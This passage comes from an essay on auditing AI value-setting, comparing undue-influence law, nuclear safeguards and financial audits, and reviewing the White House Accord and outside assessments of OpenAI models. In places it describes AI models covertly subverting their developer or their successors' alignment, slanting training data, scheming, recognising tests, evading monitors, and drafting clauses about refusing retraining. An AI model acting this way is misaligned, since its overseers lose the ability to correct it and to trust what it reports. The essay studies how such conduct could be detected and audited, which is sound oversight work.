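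Without a valid certificate, the beneficiary has to disprove undue influence. Under the earlier law, this took clear and convincing evidence (California Court of Appeal, *Estate of Shinkle*, 2002). A beneficiary who fails must pay the costs of the case, including reasonable attorneys' fees (California Legislature, 2017). If the beneficiary drafted the document, the presumption of undue influence is conclusive, so no evidence can rebut it.

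Shifting the burden of proof changes who loses when the evidence is inconclusive. Suppose 30 of 100 suspicious gifts result from undue influence, and the evidence settles half the cases involving influence and half of those without it. If challengers must prove influence, 15 improper gifts stand. If beneficiaries must disprove it, all 30 improper gifts fail, but so do 35 legitimate ones.

Horton (2008) described California's original rule on carers as novel. The California Law Revision Commission proposed limiting it to people who provide care for pay as a profession or occupation, so that it would no longer catch honest gifts to friends and volunteers. A developer that presumed undue influence behind every sentence a model had touched would similarly throw out many harmless grammar edits.

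The rule about drafters suggests a narrower presumption. If a model drafts a clause about when it may refuse retraining, it may have an interest in what the clause says. The developer could exclude any such clause unless a reviewer who had no part in the drafting checked it against the panel's vote. The auditor would need to establish only who drafted the clause and what it is about, not the model's motives.

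### Five devices the fields share

| Device | Nuclear safeguards | Animal disease | Organic food | Undue influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | Enough material that a bomb can't be excluded | Design prevalence | 5% of the EPA tolerance | A transaction that calls for explanation |
| Complete declaration | All nuclear material in the country | Register of herds | Plan and records for the farm | Financial details sent to the solicitor |
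| Added access | Additional Protocol | Tests on herds that look healthy | Inspections and laboratory tests | A meeting without the suspected influencer |
| Expiry | A new conclusion each year | Confidence falls as time passes | Yearly inspection | Covers one transaction |
| Who has to provide evidence | The country must explain anomalies | The country claiming freedom | The farmer | The person who benefits |

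Two kinds of threshold from other fields can be used in audits of AI values. A pass mark, like a design prevalence, requires the auditor to measure influence, and testing against a limit of 3 percentage points would take thousands more people than the panel has. A trigger, like the one in the mortgage cases, only requires the developer to decide in advance which clauses or tools need extra scrutiny. Triggers would take much less work, but they don't establish how much influence is acceptable after that scrutiny.

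A register of AI tools needs the same checks for omissions as a country's nuclear declaration, so the developer would have to agree in advance to searches of systems it says contain no AI.

A certification can expire on a set date or after a particular event. The IAEA repeats its assessment every year, and Rasheed (2026), in *What does the IAEA's latest nuclear assurance mean for the UAE?*, reports that the United Arab Emirates has received the broader conclusion for a fourth year. For a value document, it makes more sense for certification to expire when there is a new revision or training run than at the end of the year, since one developer may train three models in a year and another none.

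Shifting the burden of proof to the developer suits value-setting because the developer decides which records to keep. The developer has a reason to set up a drafting log before the panel meets if a missing one counts against it. But no developer can show what 1,000 citizens would have thought without chatbots, so a rule requiring proof that background influence was absent would fail honest and dishonest developers alike.

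## What do current AI audits certify, and what could a report on value-setting say?

By late 2026, outside assessors were starting to work inside AI companies, mostly to find out whether models misbehave and whether the company would notice. The schemes below take the intended values as given, but their terms show what a developer will let an outsider see and publish. The auditor of the citizens' panel would have to negotiate the same permissions.

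### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a one-page "White House Accord on Super Intelligence". The accord is voluntary, and National Law Review points out that it sets no penalties and assigns no agency to supervise it. Each company commits to controls on its models, an internal team that checks the controls, an external auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee that receives the reports.

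*White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (The Western Journal, 2026) quotes wording under which an external auditor assesses "whether the controls, monitoring, and detection are operating as intended". This tests procedure and, read literally, doesn't cover whether the controls are well designed, so a developer could pass with a weak rule that staff applied as written. The accord names cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and models that break into computer systems. It also mentions alignment, but this presumably means that a model behaves as its developer intends, regardless of who or what shaped that intention.

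Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that the accord doesn't define who may carry out the assessments, what independence requires, or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could both comply with it even if their audits differed greatly in quality. Her firm sells such assessments and might gain business from stricter standards, but *National Law Review* finds the same gaps and adds that the companies don't have to publish the audit reports.

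### Four assessors at OpenAI

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, dated 16 November 2026, announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, organisations that study the safety or inner workings of AI models. OpenAI says the work supports its commitments under the accord, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

Apollo's assessment looks most like an assurance engagement, because it tests stated claims. A post on Mowshowitz's blog, thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, lists four, which amount to this:

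- OpenAI's training didn't reward models for subversion.
- Models don't resort to it even in tough tests designed to provoke it.
- No model has tried it while working inside the company.
- If a model did plan it, OpenAI could detect the reasoning.

Subversion here means a model covertly working against its developer. All the claims but the last are negative. The claim about internal use depends heavily on the claim about detectable reasoning, which concerns the probability of detection. If monitors can't detect the reasoning behind an attempt at subversion, months of clean monitoring records are weak evidence that no model made such an attempt.

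Apollo also comes closest to auditing value-setting. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) explains that a team of six will spend four months investigating whether models try to subvert their own alignment or that of their successors. A model that deliberately slanted the training data it wrote for the next model would be subverting its successor's alignment, so Apollo might catch this kind of undue AI influence at the training stage. The investigation does not cover accidental slants or wording that a model wrote for the Model Spec.

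METR will search for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding some outputs over others. METR can set its own priorities within that run and is supposed to look for failures that OpenAI's tests missed. A second METR assessment, of OpenAI's monitoring, still depends on METR and OpenAI agreeing on its scope.

Transluce will examine how good OpenAI's alignment evaluations are and what they leave out. These evaluations are a control, so Transluce will partly be testing a control's design. Goodfire will analyse what happens inside models during training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, although it will publish some findings. An assurance report is for people who can't check for themselves, so Goodfire's work is closer to consulting than to assurance.

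thezvi complains that none of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. OpenAI has let outsiders look for bad behaviour and test its tests, but has not asked them for a process conformance audit.

### What the assessors may see and say

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September that outside evaluators would have "employee-like access". In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, says that no assessor can read the company's internal Slack messages and that only two assessors seem to be allowed to talk to employees. OpenAI replies that there are no standards yet for embedded assessments, that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors, and that assessors can ask to speak to staff it hasn't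 already approved.

These gaps would weaken an audit of value-setting more than a test of a model. An assessor can learn a lot about a model by running it, but if the rules forbid drafting with AI, the only evidence of a breach may be a message in which one drafter tells another that the chatbot's version of a clause was better.

Apollo's rules on interviews would also limit what an auditor could report about value-setting. Apollo can't publish something an employee said unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. Under the same rules, if a drafter of the panel's document admitted that a model wrote a clause, readers might learn only that the developer had declined to confirm a statement.

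Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* discloses the terms of the pilot, which was to start in early December and last six weeks. OpenAI approves the staff, decides on requests for more access, and may request redactions of non-public information. Transluce may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI for the pilot, will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused, and will give its unredacted findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

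Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) argues that a truly independent investigation wouldn't give OpenAI the final say on so much of what the assessors examine. The magazine's parent organisation has sued OpenAI, but the objection is a fair reason not to treat the results as certificates. Still, the list of refusals helps readers judge a clean report because it shows them what the company withheld.

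Auditors also have little time. After OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July, outside researchers had six days on site to investigate, and there was so much material that they had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents. According to their report, as quoted in Mother Jones, these agents have "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers". If the panel's auditor delegated the reading of the comments in the same way, a language model would be checking summaries that were also written by a language model.

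### Audits under the Digital Services Act

The European Union's Digital Services Act requires very large online platforms and search engines to pay for an independent audit every year. The European Commission designates them as very large if they have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The Commission's rules for these audits require reasonable assurance. The law also restricts auditors more tightly than the White House Accord does: an auditor can't have sold the platform other services related to the audited matters in the previous 12 months, and can't audit the same platform for more than ten years in a row.

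Some of the duties are procedural, such as running a complaints system. Others depend partly on results. A platform has to reduce systemic risks, for example to elections or children, with measures that are reasonable, proportionate and effective, so an auditor has to judge whether the measures work before giving a positive opinion on that duty. Legislators can demand reasonable assurance on a standard this loose, but two auditors may still disagree about what "effective" means.

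The law allows for cases where an auditor can't examine something or can't reach an opinion on it, but the auditor must explain why in the report.

| Scheme | Does it test procedure or result? | Does it reach the choice of values? |
|---|---|---|
| White House Accord | Procedure | No |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Mostly result, plus whether monitoring would reveal subversion | Only if a model subverts its successor's alignment |
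| METR at OpenAI | Result, with a planned test of monitoring | No |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Procedure: the quality of the evaluations | No |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Result, mainly for internal use | No |
| Digital Services Act | Both | No |

### Following a value document and choosing one

Alan Chan of GovAI, a research organisation, asks in *Transparency into Model Spec Adherence* how outsiders could know whether a model follows its value document. He distinguishes behavioural evidence, which comes from observing the model, from process evidence, which comes from what the developer does to keep the model following the document.

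Behavioural evidence includes test results, incident reports and people's own experience with the model. But a person may not notice manipulation, and a short test may miss what happens in a very long conversation. Some promised behaviours may have no clear test. Chan's example is OpenAI's safety report on GPT-5.3 Codex, which covers destructive actions on data but doesn't clearly evaluate whether the model stops to ask for approval when it should.

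Process evidence can miss things too. In July 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok began making antisemitic comments after someone made an unauthorised change to its system prompt, the standing instructions it receives before a conversation. Chan notes that the risk framework xAI published the following month describes no measures against such changes.

Both kinds of evidence start from a finished document. If a model follows a clause 98% of the time, the figure is the same whether the panel or a chatbot thought of the clause. An audit of value-setting needs its own evidence:

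| | Evidence about the procedure | Evidence about the result |
|---|---|---|
| Where the values came from | Comment files, votes, drafting log | Comparison with a document produced without AI |
| Whether the model follows them | Training steps, protection of the system prompt | Tests and records of the model's behaviour |

A developer could easily obscure which row an audit covered by announcing that an auditor had "checked our model's values". Some of Chan's suggestions, such as documenting how public input shapes the value document, relate to the top row.

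He also warns that pressure to demonstrate adherence could lead developers to write vaguer documents or leave out behaviours that are hard to achieve. The prospect of an audit would then change which values a developer adopts, and an auditor who looks only at adherence would see the scores improve.

### Four levels of AI audit

Brundage and colleagues propose a scale that rises as auditors take less on trust. The scale is for audits of safety and security, but a rough version for the panel shows what each step up would involve:

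| Level | How far the auditor depends on the company | A comparable conclusion about the panel |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Relies heavily on what it provides, mainly about one system | The condensing tool, as the developer supplied it, misfiled few comments in our tests |
| 2 | Sees more non-public information and looks at the whole company | Internal records and interviews support the developer's account of the full procedure |
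| 3 | Takes still fewer assumptions for granted | Nobody ran an unregistered model on company systems during drafting |
| 4 | Can rule out materially significant deception | Nobody falsified the records in a way that would change our conclusions |

They recommend level 1, the best of current practice, as a starting point for advanced AI generally, and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They say an audit should cover the risks of misuse, unintended behaviour, information security, and social effects such as addiction to AI. The "unintended behaviour" category might not cover a model that faithfully follows badly chosen values.

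### Accounting for all the computing power

In their sample conclusion for level 3, the auditor states that the company carried out no undisclosed training run above a certain size. An auditor could support this by accounting for all the company's computing power. A large training run needs many chips for a long time, so if the auditor can match nearly all the chips' working hours to disclosed projects, the remaining hours are enough only for a small run.

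Suppose a company has 100,000 chips and the audit covers 90 days, or 216 million chip-hours. The auditor traces 97% of these to disclosed work and leaves about 6.5 million unexplained. If each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, the largest run that could fit into the unexplained time is:

6.48 million × 3,600 × 4 × 10¹⁴ ≈ 9.3 × 10²⁴ operations

The auditor can therefore rule out an undisclosed run above 10²⁵ operations but not one above 10²⁴, because that would require tracing about 99.7% of the chip-hours. This reasoning also depends on a complete list of the company's chips, including any it rents elsewhere.

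AI drafting can't be limited this way. A large language model might need about 10¹⁴ operations to write a paragraph, which would take one of those chips a quarter of a second, and the model might run on another company's chips. A paragraph that took more computing power also doesn't necessarily have more influence on the board.

The auditor could instead try to trace where the words came from. Suppose the 80 new clauses contain 6,000 words. The drafting records show that drafters typed 4,900 of them in the logged editor and copied 900 from proposals the panel had adopted. Someone pasted in the other 200 from an unrecorded source, so the auditor can start by asking about those.

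This balance is worth having, but it proves much less than the one for chips. A drafter can read a paragraph on her phone and type it in. Small remainders can also matter, since changing "may" to "must" adds only one word but can reverse what the panel wanted. Even a perfect account would cover only what AI contributed to the text, not how it affected people's choices.

Training data suits this method better. The developer can record which model wrote each example, and the auditor can check that the examples add up to the full training set. That would support a claim such as "no model except the two on the register wrote any of this data". The auditor would still need to test those two models for hidden preferences.

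### Findings without an opinion

If the auditor can't give an opinion on something, one option is an agreed-upon procedures engagement. The client and the auditor agree on a list of checks, the auditor carries them out, and the report says what the auditor found. The international standard for this work, ISRS 4400, doesn't let the auditor draw an overall conclusion. For the panel, the report might read:

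> We carried out four checks agreed with the developer and representatives of the panel. We give no opinion and no assurance. We compared the web server's count of submissions with the condensing tool's log, and both recorded 2,400. We recounted the votes on all 120 proposals and found no differences. We compared the hash of the text the board approved with the hash in the training records, and they matched. We looked in the drafting log for new clauses with no named author and found three among 80 (clauses 14, 37 and 62).

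The auditor needs only the evidence these checks produce, but anyone who repeats a check should get the same answer. A finding like "Clause 62 reads as if AI wrote it" wouldn't meet that standard. Nobody has to define undue influence first, and a reader who cares about clause 62 can look it up.

Readers can easily take the report to show more than it does, because a page of matching numbers looks like evidence that nothing is wrong. The report also misses any problem that only an unlisted check would have found.

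### An opinion with an exception

Reasonable assurance on the procedure requires much more evidence. The auditor needs a version of the procedure dated before the panel began, complete records, and tests of each important control across the whole period. Suppose the only serious problem is the unregistered grammar assistant that two drafters used:

> In our opinion, the developer followed its procedure of 1 February in all material respects between 1 March and 25 August, except that two drafters used an unregistered grammar assistant. This opinion does not cover where panel members' views came from, later versions of the text, or other models.

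Accountants call this a qualified opinion. To limit the exception to two drafters, the auditor has to check the logs for all the drafters. If most drafters had used the assistant to rewrite clauses, a qualified opinion would be misleading, and the auditor would instead give an adverse opinion stating that the developer had not followed its procedure.

The last sentence of the opinion follows Brundage and colleagues' advice that audit findings should state the conditions under which they remain valid. Without that sentence, the developer could keep quoting the opinion after revising half the document.

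### Limited assurance on a bounded claim

The auditor could also give a conclusion on AI influence, provided the claim is narrow enough. As an earlier calculation showed, 100 ballots under AI control could have changed the results on only nine of the 120 proposals. A limited assurance report could build on that:

> The developer states that AI controlled at most 100 of the 1,000 ballots, and that those ballots could not have changed the results on 111 of the 120 proposals. A ballot counts as AI-controlled if the member copied a chatbot's recommendation. We interviewed 30 randomly chosen members, read the session records and recalculated the margins. This work gives substantially less assurance than a reasonable assurance engagement. Nothing has come to our attention that causes us to believe the statement is materially misstated.

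The vote count settles the part about the 111 proposals. The figure of 100 is harder to support. If 100 members had copied a chatbot and would all admit it, 30 interviews would have about a 96% chance of finding at least one of them. If only one in three would admit it, the chance falls to:

1 − (1 − 0.1 ÷ 3)³⁰ ≈ 64%

The auditor would then need about 90 interviews to get back to 95%. Better evidence might take less work to gather. If members voted in a room without phones or internet access, the auditor could attend some sessions and rely less on confessions, although a member could still memorize a chatbot's answers beforehand.

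Even with honest interviews, the report covers only copied ballots, so a headline such as "auditor finds no AI influence on 111 proposals" would be wrong.

### A refusal to conclude

On the broad claim, the auditor should say something less comfortable:

> The developer asked us to conclude whether the values in the revised document are free of undue AI influence. We do not express a conclusion, favourable or unfavourable, because we lack sufficient evidence. We could not establish what panel members would have thought if they had not used chatbots earlier, and we had no reliable way to estimate how the panel would have voted without AI.

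Accountants call this a disclaimer. An auditor needs evidence to issue one, because they have to explain what was missing and why other work couldn't replace it. They also can't use a disclaimer to hide problems they found. If a drafter's log shows that she copied a clause from a chatbot after the panel had voted for the opposite, the auditor has evidence of undue influence and should report it.

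An auditor shouldn't normally accept an assurance job that looks certain to end in a disclaimer. This report would make sense if a law required the engagement, or if evidence the auditor had expected went missing halfway through. Otherwise, the auditor could decline that part of the work and explain why in the report on the procedure. Either way, the developer couldn't truthfully announce that its auditor had found the values free of undue influence.

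### How American auditors join two opinions

Larger companies listed in the United States already get two opinions from one audit. The auditor gives one opinion on whether the controls over financial reporting were effective at the end of the year, and another on whether the accounts for the whole year are right. Under AS 2201, a PCAOB standard, the auditor plans the tests of the controls and the accounts together.

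An auditor can give a company an adverse opinion on its controls and a clean one on its accounts. The accounts may be correct despite poor controls, perhaps because the auditor found the errors and the company fixed them.

Testing the controls can reduce the testing needed on the accounts. In the audit risk example, the auditor assessed an 80% inherent risk that the condensing tool would mishandle 2% of the comments, and accepted a 5% audit risk. If the auditor does not rely on the staff's check, the allowed detection risk is 5% ÷ 80% = 6.25%, which requires reading about 135 comments. If testing shows that the check misses the problem only 20% of the time, the allowed detection risk rises to about 31%, and reading about 60 comments is enough.

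Checking the accounts also provides evidence about the controls. If the auditor finds a large error that the company's controls would have missed, the controls probably have a serious weakness. But finding no errors doesn't show that the controls work, since the company may have been lucky that year. AS 2201 requires the auditor to test the controls directly.

For the panel, the second opinion could be about whether the 80 new clauses say what the panel voted for. Readers who don't know which clauses staff found difficult could compare each clause with the vote. If they found one that reversed a decision, both the document and the board review that let the clause through would be wrong. The opinion couldn't be about undue influence in general, because the auditor has no equivalent of accounting standards to measure it against.

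### Procedure, result or both?

If the developer pays for only one audit, checking the procedure is the safest choice. The records exist, auditors know the methods, and the certificate can be true even if no one agrees on what "undue" means. For choices that a fair vote can settle, this audit may be all that anyone needs. But the developer writes the procedure, so it could leave out the most important decisions and still pass every year. Panel members could insist on approving the procedure beforehand, and the auditor could test its design as well as its operation, which would deal with most weak rules. Someone worried about what chatbots taught the members at home would still learn from the certificate only that the auditor hadn't examined this.

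People who distrust paperwork will prefer to test the result. A laboratory could have found the industrial silicone in PIP's implants without relying on the invoices. But Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing a finished model is not enough. The Hugging Face incident arose much earlier in development, and many risks depend on the company's procedures as much as on the model. Models may also recognise a test. An auditor can learn even less about how a clause was written from reading the finished text.

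A defender of testing results can answer that the cause of a failure doesn't always matter. If the panel voted for a clause and the document contains the opposite, the auditor can report the failure before knowing who caused it. This is a good reason to search for failures, as METR is doing at OpenAI, but a weaker reason to issue certificates when the search finds none.

Such reports also need careful wording. In its July 2026 assessment of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, listed in *Scheming research*, Apollo Research said it had found no evidence of a "substantially higher risk of catastrophic scheming than the tested baselines". Scheming here means secretly pursuing goals the developer didn't intend. This conclusion compares the model with other models, so it would still hold if all of them carried the same serious risk.

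A combined audit uses each kind of evidence to check the other. Desai describes a recent example in which the American accountants' institute AICPA and the company AIUC are pairing SOC 2 examinations with technical tests of AI agents, repeated every quarter. A combined audit of the panel could give reasonable assurance on the procedure and an opinion on whether the clauses match the votes.

Combining a procedure audit with result tests doesn't help if both depend on the same access. An auditor who can't read the drafters' messages will miss an admission in them during both checks. Rice and Weber found weak warnings in companies' control reports, even though those companies also had their accounts audited. The auditor should therefore base some of the result tests on evidence the developer doesn't hold, such as members' own copies of the comments they sent in.

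A combined report might also mislead more people than a narrow one, because two clean opinions could be mistaken for a verdict on the values themselves. A statement on the first page that the auditor gives no such verdict would help people who open the report. To reach people who see only the developer's announcement, the auditor's contract could require the developer to quote that statement wherever it advertises the opinions.
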